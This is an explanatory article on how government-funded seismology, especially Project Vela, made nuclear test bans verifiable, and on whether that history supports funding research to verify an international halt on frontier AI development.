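# Seismic verification of nuclear test bans as a precedent for research on verifying a halt to AI development

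## Test bans, AI halts and the argument that connects them

A nuclear test ban is a treaty that limits test explosions of nuclear weapons. Governments signed three between 1963 and 1996, and throughout they argued over verification, the process by which one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Underground tests caused the most trouble because the only sign of a well-buried explosion from abroad is a slight shaking of the ground, which small earthquakes also produce. In 1959 the United States government began funding a large research programme in seismology, Project Vela, so that its negotiators could tell the two apart. In 2026 policy analysts and engineers took up that programme as a model for AI. They want governments to fund research that would let rival states check limits on AI development, up to and including an AI halt, which is an agreement to stop training or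 developing AI systems beyond a stated limit.

### Why states wanted to stop testing, and why tests went underground

Public pressure for a ban began with fallout, the radioactive debris that a nuclear explosion throws into the air. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. The U.S. Department of State's official history, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, puts its force at about 15 million tons of TNT, almost double the prediction. Fallout spread over a far larger area than anyone had estimated. It sickened people living on an atoll and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One of the fishermen died. Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in chemistry that year, predicted that more people would die of cancer if testing in the open air continued. Edward Teller, a physicist who promoted nuclear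 weapons development, replied that cigarettes shortened lives far more than fallout did.

Testing also drove the arms race, since designers on both sides needed explosions to learn whether new warheads worked. A ban would slow weapons development as well as reduce fallout. Early in 1958 a US government panel under the physicist Hans Bethe saw a national advantage in slowing development, because the United States was ahead and continued testing by both powers would rapidly erode its lead (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). Supporters of a ban also hoped to discourage new nuclear states. France exploded its first bomb in February 1960, while the talks were continuing.

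The testers had their own reasons to dislike fallout. Gerald Johnson, who ran the test programme of the Livermore weapons laboratory, remembered waiting up to three weeks in 1956 for winds that would carry the debris somewhere acceptable. On 19 September 1957 the United States set off Rainier, a small device buried in Nevada. It was the first underground nuclear explosion to keep all its radioactive products in the rock, but containing them also made the test harder to detect. A test in the atmosphere gives off radio waves, sound waves and debris that aircraft can collect, and a test at sea sends sound a long way through the water. A test like Rainier sends out only seismic waves. Contained underground tests therefore did the least harm to bystanders but were the easiest to hide, and they could still serve the arms race.

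The three treaties divide along this line.

| Treaty | Date of signature | What it forbids | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 5 August 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water; underground explosions only if debris crosses the country's borders | 10 October 1963 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | July 1974 | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | 11 December 1990 |
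| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 24 September 1996 | All nuclear explosions, military or civilian | Not in force |

The 1963 treaty between the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom covered the environments where, according to the State Department, both sides agreed they could already police a ban. Its text, reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, provides for no inspectors or monitoring system. The parties relied on national technical means, the diplomatic term for monitoring that a state does by itself from outside the other's territory. Testing then moved underground and continued at about one test a week for thirty years.

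The 1974 treaty bound only the two superpowers. It capped the size of underground tests without stopping them, and the Federation of American Scientists' reference page *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* records that each side announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit, fourteen years before the treaty took legal effect. The 1996 treaty bans all nuclear tests but has not taken effect, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* describes. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it. It takes effect only once 44 named states have signed and ratified it, and those that have not ratified include China and the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Even so, only North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century.

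### How to measure an explosion from far away

The 150-kiloton limit applies to a nuclear explosion's yield, the energy it releases, expressed as the mass of TNT that would release the same amount. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017), 150 kilotons is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and the 1954 test at Bikini yielded 15,000 kilotons. The Rainier test yielded 1.7 kilotons. A foreign government cannot observe the yield of a buried explosion directly, so it has to estimate it from the seismic waves.

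Body waves travel through the Earth's deep interior. The fastest, the P-wave, squeezes and stretches the rock much as sound does air, and the slower S-wave shakes the rock at right angles to its path. Surface waves spread along the outside of the Earth. At a distant station, a body wave typically oscillates between once every two seconds and five times a second, while a surface wave oscillates only about once every twenty seconds. Seismologists therefore measure two magnitudes for the same event, body-wave magnitude (mb) and surface-wave magnitude (Ms).

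Both scales are logarithmic. One unit more means waves ten times as large, after a correction for distance. The relation between magnitude and yield is logarithmic too:

$$m_b = a + b \log_{10} Y$$

Here Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to explosions of known size. Richards and Zavales quote a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for the US test site in Nevada, and a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for the main Soviet site, in East Kazakhstan. With b at about 0.75, doubling the yield adds less than a quarter of a unit to the magnitude, so a small error in magnitude produces a large error in yield. The constants differ between sites because the local rock and the rock along the waves' path transmit the explosion's energy differently. An event of magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 in East Kazakhstan, so a government that applied the Nevada formula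 to a Soviet test would overestimate its yield about fourfold.

Before anyone can estimate an explosion's yield, they must detect that an event occurred and identify what kind of event it was. The Rainier test showed how different these tasks are. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that the most distant detection was at 250 miles (about 400 kilometres). After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a wiggle on a seismic record from Alaska. But the same record showed numerous wiggles of about that size within 24 hours. Around ten earthquakes a day, worldwide, produce waves comparable to Rainier's, so a wiggle at roughly the right moment proved little by itself.

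### What an AI halt would forbid

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly as it processes training data. Training the most capable models, called frontier models, takes so much arithmetic that developers spread it over many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Besides electricity and cooling, the chips need fast connections to one another because they have to keep exchanging partial results.

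Researchers call the processing done in a training run compute, and usually measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. The total for a run is the number of chips, times the operations each one performs per second, times the number of seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 100 days would use about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A treaty could state its limit in FLOP. This would be different from limiting the size of the data centre, because twice as many chips would reach the same total in half the time.

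Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The distinction between inference and training matters for any halt. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, points out that most chips that can run AI can also train it. A state that owned such chips could claim it was only serving users, and other states would need a way to check.

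*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper by three MIRI researchers, distinguishes limits on training, on post-training (further adjustment of a model after the main run) and on inference. Which of these a government needs depends on how late it acts. If dangerous models already exist, a ban on new training runs leaves them in operation, so the halt must also cover inference. Research complicates a halt further, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty therefore covers research as well as chips, and its Article IX would oblige each party to have a domestic agency that penalises researchers for work on restricted topics. Barnett and colleagues also describe a plan that would instead restrict supply by pausing production of new AI chips worldwide.

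Milder proposals use many of the same mechanisms. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommended "pacing", in which governments would set risk thresholds for the use of AI to automate AI research. If a threshold were crossed, they would encourage companies to move staff and chips to safety work and to wider use of existing models. IFP says that AI might still advance faster under pacing than it does today. A state would still want to know whether its rival was complying, even though pacing is not a halt.

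### Why some people who think alignment very hard work on verification

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. MIRI's staff are among the pessimists about it, and write that building powerful AI under current conditions "most likely kills everyone on Earth". They work on chip inventories and power meters because a verified halt could give alignment research more time. If alignment is very hard, the research will probably not be finished before someone builds a system that requires it. A little extra progress at the present pace would make little difference to that, but a long delay could make a large one. A company or country that stops alone only gives the lead to the next, so they all have to stop, and each will want evidence that the others really have. Producing that evidence is an engineering problem that technical researchers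 can work on now, whether or not alignment research is making progress.

Research on verifying a halt also has to start early. Barnett and colleagues listed 35 measures that a halt might use and graded how ready each was. Fewer than half got the top grade, among them periodic inspections of data centres and the tracking of chip shipments. Eight had no working prototype, including chips that securely report their own location. A government that decided on a halt during an emergency could use only the measures that already existed. It might have to switch off whole data centres because it could not check which work inside them was harmless.

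People can support building verification tools without sharing MIRI's forecast. IFP calls the risks hard to evaluate and supports the research as an option worth having. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that by late July 2026 many employees had asked the US government to help build such tools in case a slowdown became necessary.

### The argument from precedent

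Advocates of this research often point to the test bans. IFP wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund AI verification on the precedent of Project Vela, which the same agency ran under its earlier name, ARPA. In Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an engineering firm names Vela as an inspiration for the field; Amodo builds verification hardware and would stand to gain from the funding. Neither sets the reasoning out in steps. Written out, it runs roughly like this:

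1. Distrust about compliance blocked a comprehensive test ban.
2. Government-funded research reduced the uncertainty about compliance.
3. That reduction helped to make test bans possible.
4. Distrust about compliance blocks an AI halt in a similar way.
5. Research could reduce the uncertainty about compliance with an AI halt too.

The conclusion is that governments should pay for the research now, because it would make a halt achievable. Premise 3 matters more than its position in the list suggests. If seismology improved and the treaties came about for unrelated reasons, a new Vela might produce excellent instruments but no agreement, even if all the other premises were true. Advocates differ in how much they claim. IFP writes only that the ability to verify is "often necessary" before parties will sign, so other obstacles could remain. Its director of emerging technology policy, Tim Fist,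 goes further in the Center for Humane Technology's podcast conversation *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, citing the seismic network of the 1996 treaty as an example of technology that "enabled an agreement to happen".

Premise 1, that distrust stood in the way of a test ban, is the least disputed of the five. The State Department's history calls verification the "central and most persistent barrier" to a treaty. Washington feared secret tests, and Moscow feared that inspectors would be spies. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) adds that the problem was never purely technical. In early 1963 the Soviet leader offered three on-site inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. In Daley's view, each number reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept.

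Few people deny that the research reduced the uncertainty (premise 2), at least in the long run. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted to in 1963. Some early findings, however, had made American officials less confident.

Premise 3, that the research helped to bring about the bans, is contested, partly on grounds of chronology. IFP describes Vela as a project to verify compliance with the 1963 treaty. That description fits the branch of the programme that DARPA's *Vela* puts first, which covered sensors for explosions in space, in the upper atmosphere and under water. But Vela's seismologists worked from 1959 on underground explosions, which the 1963 treaty left legal, and Richards and Zavales date the greatest improvements in the seismologists' methods to the years after the treaty.

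Advocates can cite the AI companies themselves to support the claim that distrust blocks an AI halt in a similar way (premise 4). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the companies' leaders were converging on the view that a slowdown may be needed but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Daley doubts that the obstacle is always distrust. Some nuclear agreements depended on each side accepting that neither could get decisively ahead. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader may not want to stop, and no instrument can give it an interest in restraint.

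People who all favour doing the research disagree about the last claim, that it could do for AI what it did for seismology (premise 5). An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with serious effort, while rules on mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles. MIRI's staff warn that indirect signs of training, such as power use, are hard to make reliable when a state is trying to cheat. Daley objects instead that data revealing a forbidden training run may also reveal how a laboratory works or how quickly a country can mobilise its chips. He argues that better analysis therefore gives the inspected side more reason to refuse access, and can reduce what the two governments are willing to sign.

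## What government-funded seismology learned to do

The second premise of the argument from precedent is that government-funded research reduced the uncertainty about compliance. This premise depends on how little seismologists could do before that funding. In the late 1950s only a few tens of institutions in the world practised seismology, according to Richards and Zavales. Their instruments recorded on paper, covered a narrow range of frequencies and could not register both strong and weak signals. People outside an institution rarely saw its records. The National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation* recounts that several groups had set up sets of similar stations, essentially independently of one another. In the United States the whole field received about $0.7 million a year in national support.

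### The Berkner Panel and Project Vela

In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva and outlined a network of about 170 monitoring posts for a future test ban. American underground tests that October suggested that the network would identify far fewer events than the experts had thought. President Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, asked a Panel on Seismic Improvement how to make up the shortfall without adding staffed posts. Lloyd Berkner chaired the panel, and historians usually call it the Berkner Panel. Its twelve members included Hans Bethe, the mathematician John Tukey, and the seismologists Frank Press and Carl Romney.

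The Panel on Seismic Improvement met for two days in January 1959 and identified four improvements that existing technology allowed. Each post could have 100 seismometers instead of ten. Some instruments could go down boreholes several thousand feet deep, where there is less noise. Automatic stations 170 km apart could fill the gaps between the posts. Analysts could also study surface waves, whereas the Geneva design relied mainly on the first movement of the P-wave. The panel added in its report that seismology had never had the support that many other sciences enjoyed (Panel on Seismic Improvement, 1959).

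By March the panel had recommended modern instruments at 100 to 200 of the world's existing stations and outlined budgets of about $18 million a year, some 25 times what the field had been getting. A further $12 million a year for two years would pay for underground explosions, chemical and nuclear, to give seismologists more than a handful of examples to study. The State Department's *Memorandum for Killian* (1959) lists the main recommendations. Universities, companies and government laboratories would all do the research, but as a "single package" with central direction and funding. One laboratory would be responsible for turning the results into a working system.

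The Department of Defense began the programme on 2 September 1959 and gave ARPA the money for it. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) lists three goals for the programme: to detect smaller events, find effective criteria for identifying them, and develop techniques for on-site inspection. The seismic branch was called Vela Uniform. Bates, who worked at ARPA, reported in *Vela Uniform* (1961) that the branch's funding grew from $10 million in its first fiscal year to a rate of about $66 million in its second, making it the country's largest project in terrestrial science.

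Those sums covered test explosions and prototype stations as well as research, which is probably why other counts are lower. The National Academies' *Major Federal Earthquake Programs* puts all federal spending on seismological research at about $500,000 in 1957 and almost $30 million in 1961. The National Research Council's total for seismology before 1970 is $202 million, much of which went to building and running large installations. By any of these counts, the government made a small academic field many times larger within about two years.

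### A standard network

Much of the early benefit came from standardizing instruments. The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network, which Vela largely paid for, began with 123 stations, most of them outside the United States. Each had the same six seismometers, three for quick vibrations of around one a second and three for slow ones. The designers split the range this way to keep the ground's constant trembling, at periods of about three to nine seconds, off the records.

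Each station kept time with a crystal clock accurate to one part in ten million. The equipment added a calibration pulse at the start and end of every record, so seismologists could work out how the instrument had responded and compare the heights of waves recorded in different countries. A central office copied the records and distributed them. The National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network* estimates that Vela Uniform had contributed about $9 million by 1967, roughly half the cost, with American and foreign institutions paying the rest.

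The network proved useful almost at once. On 11 October 1961 the Soviet Union set off its first underground nuclear explosion, with a magnitude of about 4.8. Six of the new stations recorded it, along with one in Sweden, and analysts apparently recognised it as a nuclear test, but few published lists named it as the first Soviet underground test until the 1980s.

Vela began to withdraw its support for the seismic stations after 1967, and no other agency fully replaced it. By the mid-1970s, three quarters of the stations had gone five years without a visit for calibration and maintenance.

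### From a wiggle to an event

To find out whether a foreign state has tested a bomb, an analyst has to detect a signal, work out which records from different stations belong to the same event, locate the event, and then identify it. Mistakes at one step carry over to the next.

Background noise, rather than the sensitivity of the instruments, limits seismic detection. By the 1980s seismometers could register ground movements about as small as the spacing between atoms, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress. But wind, waves, tides, traffic and distant earthquakes also move the ground, so improving detection mostly means reducing the noise that reaches the seismometer. Vela's researchers found that placing seismometers in deep boreholes improved the ratio of signal to noise by a factor of five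 or ten, close to the factor of ten, or one full unit of magnitude, that the Berkner Panel had hoped for.

Arrays, which are clusters of seismometers a few kilometres across, reduce noise by averaging. A wave from a known direction crosses the array at a predictable speed, so an analyst can shift each record by the right fraction of a second until the wave lines up on all of them, then add the records together. The wave reinforces itself while the noise, which differs from one instrument to the next, partly cancels. If the noise at each instrument were completely independent, n instruments would improve the ratio like this:

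$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \propto \frac{n}{\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n}$$

If each instrument's noise were independent, going from ten instruments to 100 would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 3.2. The Berkner Panel counted on only 1.5 to 2.5, because neighbouring instruments share some of their noise and nobody yet had good measurements of how much. Vela's arrays, with special filtering of the data, improved detection considerably.

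Between about 1,000 and 2,000 km from an event, a layer deep in the Earth spreads the seismic waves out, so the signal is weak or missing, but beyond 2,000 km it becomes strong again. This helped the United States, whose stations had to stay outside Soviet territory. When France tested a bomb under the Algerian desert in May 1962, several of the new standard stations detected it from far away.

The second step, association, deals with doubts like the one over Rainier's wiggle in Alaska. A single station cannot show which event a signal came from, but several can, because an event at a given place and time should produce a P-wave at each station at a time that can be calculated:

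$$t_i = t_0 + T(d_i, h)$$

Here t₀ is the time of the event, dᵢ its distance from station i, h its depth, and T the travel time that seismologists have tabulated from earlier events. A detection that doesn't arrive at the predicted time came from something else. The same equation gives the event's location. It has four unknowns (latitude, longitude, depth and time), so locating an event takes at least four stations, and each additional one provides a check. Both uses depend on accurate arrival times, which is why the standard network needed such good clocks.

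Depth is the hardest of the four to determine, because at a distant station the signal from a deeper event looks much like the signal from a slightly earlier one. In December 1961 the United States exploded a 3-kiloton device called Gnome in a salt formation in New Mexico, and seismologists tested their methods on it. They estimated its depth at about 130 km, but it was actually about 350 metres. Since nobody can drill to 130 km, an analyst who trusted the estimate would have classified Gnome as an earthquake.

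The error came from the travel-time tables, which did not allow for waves moving through the crust at different speeds in different regions. Seismologists could correct the tables using explosions whose position and time they knew, but they had few of those for Soviet territory. A decade later, Whitham (1971) still complained that the nuclear powers had not published enough such data for their test sites. The research at first made things look worse because it exposed an error that nobody had known about.

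### Why the first-motion test failed

In 1958 the only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was to see which way the ground moved first. An explosion pushes rock outward on every side, so the first P-wave should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, squeezing the rock in some directions and stretching it in others, so the ground should rise first at some stations and drop first at others.

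The physics is sound, but the test requires very clear records. The first swing is often small, and the P-wave tends to emerge from the noise as a gradually growing oscillation. An analyst who misses a slight initial drop and reads the next swing instead will record a rise. After the October 1958 tests, American seismologists concluded that the first motion had to be at least three times the noise level, rather than twice as they had earlier thought. A station could therefore detect many events that were too weak for it to identify.

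The test also could not prove that an event was an explosion. One clear drop proved an earthquake, but rises at every station with a clear record still left some doubt, because those stations might all lie in directions where an earthquake squeezes the rock. At most stations, a technician could turn a rise into a drop by switching a few wires. This worried Western experts because the suspected state would run many of the stations.

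Don Leet of Harvard, a specialist in quarry blasting, noticed that nuclear explosions often produced a strong P-wave and no S-wave, whereas an earthquake's S-wave is usually stronger than its P-wave. He called this pattern the "lonesome P", but it too proved an unreliable sign of an explosion, because many explosions did produce S-waves.

### Why comparing Ms with mb worked

Seismologists eventually learned to distinguish explosions from earthquakes by comparing body waves with surface waves. An explosion acts on a small volume of rock and ends quickly, so it generates slow surface waves only weakly. An earthquake of the same body-wave magnitude (mb) usually involves longer-lasting slip along a larger fault, so its surface waves are much stronger. If an event has a high mb but a low surface-wave magnitude (Ms), it was probably an explosion.

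James Brune and colleagues compared records from more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions. They reported in 1963 that most of the earthquakes had surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from any explosion whose faster waves were the same size. An explosion in the Aleutian Islands gave an even clearer result. Its surface-wave magnitude (Ms) was 3.9, while Robert Liebermann and Paul Pomeroy calculated that an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude (mb) would have had an Ms of about 6.1. That difference of 2.2 units means the explosion's surface waves were about 160 times weaker than an earthquake's. Liebermann and Pomeroy then applied the comparison to two events in southern Algeria and correctly identified both as nuclear tests.

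The margin is usually smaller than that. For explosions and earthquakes in Nevada, measurements from 1971 showed an average gap of 0.8 units at the same mb, and

$$10^{0.8} \approx 6.3$$

so an earthquake's surface waves were about six times larger. A factor of six is still easy to measure, provided that the surface waves rise above the noise at all. The method appeared reliable to below mb 4. The two groups also showed no sign of merging at the low end, so it might work for smaller events if seismologists could record their surface waves. That is a real restriction, because the weakness that gives an explosion away also makes its surface waves hard to record.

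The Berkner Panel had already seen a "striking" difference between the surface waves of earthquakes and explosions in January 1959, on instruments that nobody had designed for the purpose. It guessed that surface waves could identify at least a quarter of earthquakes comparable to explosions of 5 kilotons or more, and said the true share might be much larger, but it had data from only a few explosions. Developing a routine test took more explosions, calibrated long-period instruments in many countries and several years of work on measuring body-wave and surface-wave magnitudes consistently. The test is the programme's best example of what sustained funding could do, though it came too late for the negotiators of 1958 to 1963.

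### Fewer earthquakes to explain

Most seismic events can be identified without comparing their surface-wave and body-wave magnitudes (Ms:mb). Nobody can drill 30 km down, so an event deeper than that is an earthquake. An explosion well out at sea would be hard to prepare unnoticed and would send sound through the water. In *Seismic Methods for Verifying Nuclear Test Bans* (1983), Lynn Sykes, Jack Evernden and Inés Cifuentes found that 90% of events of mb 4.5 and above were deeper than 30 km, more than 25 km out to sea, or both. The Ms:mb comparison identified all of the remaining 10%.

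Gnome is a reason for some caution about the 90% figure, since the rule depends on accurate estimates of depth and position. Those estimates improved during the 1960s, when the number of earthquakes that seismologists routinely located, and the precision of the locations, rose by a factor of three to five.

The problem also shrank because the early counts of earthquakes were wrong. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, American seismologists thought in 1959 that about 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were larger than a 1-kiloton explosion. Their Soviet colleagues eventually said 3,000. The two sides disagreed partly about what magnitude a 1-kiloton explosion would have, and so about how small an earthquake to count.

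For the Soviet Union, American officials had been extrapolating from earthquake records for just two years, 1932 and 1936. By 1962 researchers had better data:

| Shallow earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate, 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Above magnitude 4.75 | 100 | about 40 |
| Above magnitude 4.0 | 600 | 170 |

Estimates at the time were that only about 10 to 15 events a year of magnitude 4.75 or more would remain unidentified. The change over the longer run was larger. Romney, who worked for the Air Force, had told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s it had become clear that the number was approximately zero.

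Some findings showed that verification would be harder. Signals from the same explosion varied considerably in strength with direction. A test in alluvium, a loose, gravelly soil, produced waves only a seventh as large as one in tuff, the soft volcanic rock in which Rainier took place. A state could therefore hide a bigger bomb in alluvium, although the ground above would probably collapse into a visible crater. Seismologists also had to consider decoupling, the use of a large cavity to muffle an explosion.

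### How small an explosion seismologists could detect

The estimates below mix two scales and two tasks, because the people who made them did.

| Date | Stations | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Those already in place | Detection and identification of 90% of events of 20 kilotons and up, but only 5% of those of 1 kiloton and up |
| 1959 | The proposed Geneva network | Detection down to magnitude 4 to 4.5 |
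| Early 1960s | One new US array, at Fort Sill, Oklahoma | Detection of magnitude 4 from over 2,000 miles away; reliable identification only from about 5 kilotons |
| 1960s | The standard network | Identification down to mb 4.5 |
| 1988 | Seismic networks in general | Detection and identification below 1 kiloton, if nobody tries to hide the explosion |
| 1994 | A design for an international network of about 50 stations and arrays | Detection and location down to magnitude 3 to 3.5 in much of Eurasia and North America |

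The threshold falls by a full unit between the second row and the last, but only part of that came from better technology. The 1994 design had far fewer posts than the Geneva network, and Richards and Zavales think the Geneva network, if built, would have monitored the whole world down to about mb 3. Romney's estimate for it was too pessimistic. So part of Vela's achievement was to show that the methods were better than the government's advisers had believed. This supports the second premise as much as a new instrument would, because uncertainty was the obstacle to a treaty. The standard network would still have needed more stations in Eurasia to detect events there and police the Soviet Union.

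Progress since the 1980s has been harder to summarise as one number, because the smallest explosions are the easiest to hide. Below a few kilotons, seismologists have more earthquakes and mining blasts to sort through, and a country testing in secret has more ways to weaken the signal. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore set the threshold for high-confidence monitoring by the United States above the threshold for detecting an explosion that nobody had tried to hide.

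Seismologists disagreed about how well a total ban could be monitored. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, argued that networks of seismometers could monitor one even if a state took extreme measures to escape detection. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, a paper in *Science* from the Livermore weapons laboratory, replied in effect that even extensive networks inside a country could not guarantee that every explosion would be identified. Both claims can be true, because every network has a threshold below which it cannot reliably identify explosions. The dispute was largely about whether explosions that small would matter.

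The network set up for the 1996 treaty detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea carried out from 2006 to 2017, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. Analysts quickly reported each test to the states that had signed. The three seismologists, who spent their careers at the Norwegian institute NORSAR, take this as confirmation that the treaty's verification is adequate. By November 2021, 303 of the network's planned 337 facilities had been certified, including ones that listen for sound in the air and oceans or sample the air for radioactive particles.

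That goes somewhat beyond what the tests can show, because North Korea announced them and made no evident attempt to disguise them. They are good evidence that the network detects undisguised explosions and that analysts can identify them. A small test muffled in a cavity would pose a different problem. Still, the methods have kept improving. The Federation of American Scientists' *Monitoring Nuclear Testing is Getting Easier*, drawing on a 2017 Los Alamos review, describes dramatic gains over the preceding two decades.

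The treaty's monitoring network has direct roots in Vela. From 1968 to 1970, Norway used ARPA's money to build a seismic array 110 km across. In 1976 ARPA decided to cut it back, and NORSAR's staff and American colleagues then developed a much smaller kind of array, designed for high-frequency waves from events within about 3,000 km. The first of these had 25 sensors in a circle 3 km wide, and other countries copied it. In 2000 the original Norwegian array became the network's first certified station.

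### What earth scientists and the military gained

The standard network transformed the study of the Earth. Once seismologists could locate thousands of earthquakes precisely, they saw that most lay in narrow, nearly continuous belts, which turned out to be the edges of the moving plates that make up the Earth's outer shell. First motions had been disappointing as a test for small explosions, but they worked well for large earthquakes, which produce clear ones. The pattern of rises and drops around the world shows how a fault moved. With the network, the share of these readings that were inconsistent with the rest fell from about 20% to less than 1%. Seismologists used these data to show that the sea floor along certain ocean fractures slides in the direction predicted by the new theory of plate tectonics, opposite to the one most geologists had assumed.

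Foreign institutions that accepted the instruments did get better earth science. But according to *Seismograph diplomacy*, a study of the network's history, the United States presented the network as an advance in basic seismology and kept its full surveillance purpose from the participating nations.

American defence officials wanted the results whether or not a treaty followed, because they needed to know what the Soviet Union was testing and underground explosions had become the main source of that knowledge. Gathering intelligence and verifying a treaty required much the same instruments. Van Atta, in a history of the agency, describes Vela simply as a programme to detect Soviet weapons tests. In 1959, Killian's advisers on high-altitude explosions asked for a study of how to gather intelligence on Soviet tests in space "if such tests are legal". *Seismology in Support of Negotiation,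 Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban Treaties* (Jih, 2024) credits the same Defense Department research with providing the technical basis for all American test-ban negotiations.

This helps to explain why funding continued even without a comprehensive ban. ARPA's seismic research budget was $31 million in 1970, fell to $8 million in 1979 and rose to $18 million by 1982. Continued underground testing also helped the researchers, since each test gave them another explosion to measure. A research programme on AI verification could not assume that it would have a funder with the same motives or as many examples to study.

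The military interest also delayed some of the research. Vela's plans included small nuclear explosions for seismic research, which the Defense Department also intended to use to study the effects of weapons. Soviet negotiators objected that the explosions could help the Americans develop new bombs. The two governments could not agree on safeguards, and Washington postponed the explosions.

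## How much uncertainty governments would accept, 1958 to 1963

A government could learn from better seismology how likely it was to catch a secret test, but not whether that likelihood was high enough to justify signing a treaty. Verification is adequate when the remaining uncertainty about compliance is low enough for a government to accept. Between 1958 and 1963, Washington and Moscow never agreed on how much uncertainty was acceptable for underground tests. The disagreement affected nearly every technical question they discussed, including which stations' readings to include in an average.

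### Why instruments cannot set the standard

If seismologists know the noise at each station and how quickly seismic waves weaken with distance, they can calculate the probability that a network will identify an explosion of a given yield. *The politics of verification*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), calls such figures credible but finds no objective way to decide how high the probability should be. A government that wants assurance for itself might insist on 90%, while one that only wants to deter cheating might settle for 30%, since few leaders would cheat if they faced a 30% risk of exposure.

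The case for the lower figure is stronger if a cheat needs several tests. If the network catches each test with probability p, and the chances are independent, then over n tests

$$P(\text{caught at least once}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each test has a 30% chance (p) of being exposed, a state that tests five times has an 83% chance of exposure, and one that tests ten times has a 97% chance. A state that needs only one test still has a 70% chance of avoiding exposure. How high p needs to be therefore depends on how much a state could gain from one or two small explosions, which is a question about weapons and strategy.

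In the 1970s, American governments called a treaty adequately verifiable if their intelligence services would detect any militarily significant cheating in time for an effective response. A later version, the Baker-Nitze test, also covers small violations that add up to something significant, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing*. Both versions leave room for disagreement about what is significant. Some of the American officials SIPRI describes cared only about violations that could change the military balance. Others wanted to catch even trivial ones, because they thought a state that got away with small breaches would try larger ones. A third group wanted proof that the Soviet Union was not cheating at all, which no evidence could provide because a perfectly hidden violation looks the same as compliance.

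Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, followed these arguments through four decades of test-ban diplomacy. She concluded that governments agreed on verification when the important players at home and abroad wanted a treaty and thought that workable checks would not cost too much. She gave two reasons for the failures: the superpowers checked on each other as adversaries, which increased the temptation to cheat or spy, and people who did not want a treaty used the real difficulties of verification to block one. The second reason is hard to establish in any particular case, because someone who sincerely doubts that verification would work can make the same technical argument as someone trying to block a treaty.

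### One test and 170 posts

Before diplomats negotiated a test ban, President Eisenhower wanted scientists to establish whether one could be monitored. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a ban was a political matter, but then gave way. The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958. The American secretary of state told reporters that he did not expect his scientists to need political guidance, though the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

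Rainier was the only underground nuclear test that the experts could use as evidence, so every estimate of what a network could do was an extrapolation from 1.7 kilotons in one kind of rock. Yevgeny Fedorov, the geophysicist who led the Soviet delegation, proposed 100 to 110 posts, spaced to pick up the sound of explosions in the atmosphere. He relied heavily on existing seismic stations to distinguish earthquakes from underground explosions. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history of the negotiations, reports that by Western estimates this network would have identified only half of all 5-kiloton underground explosions.

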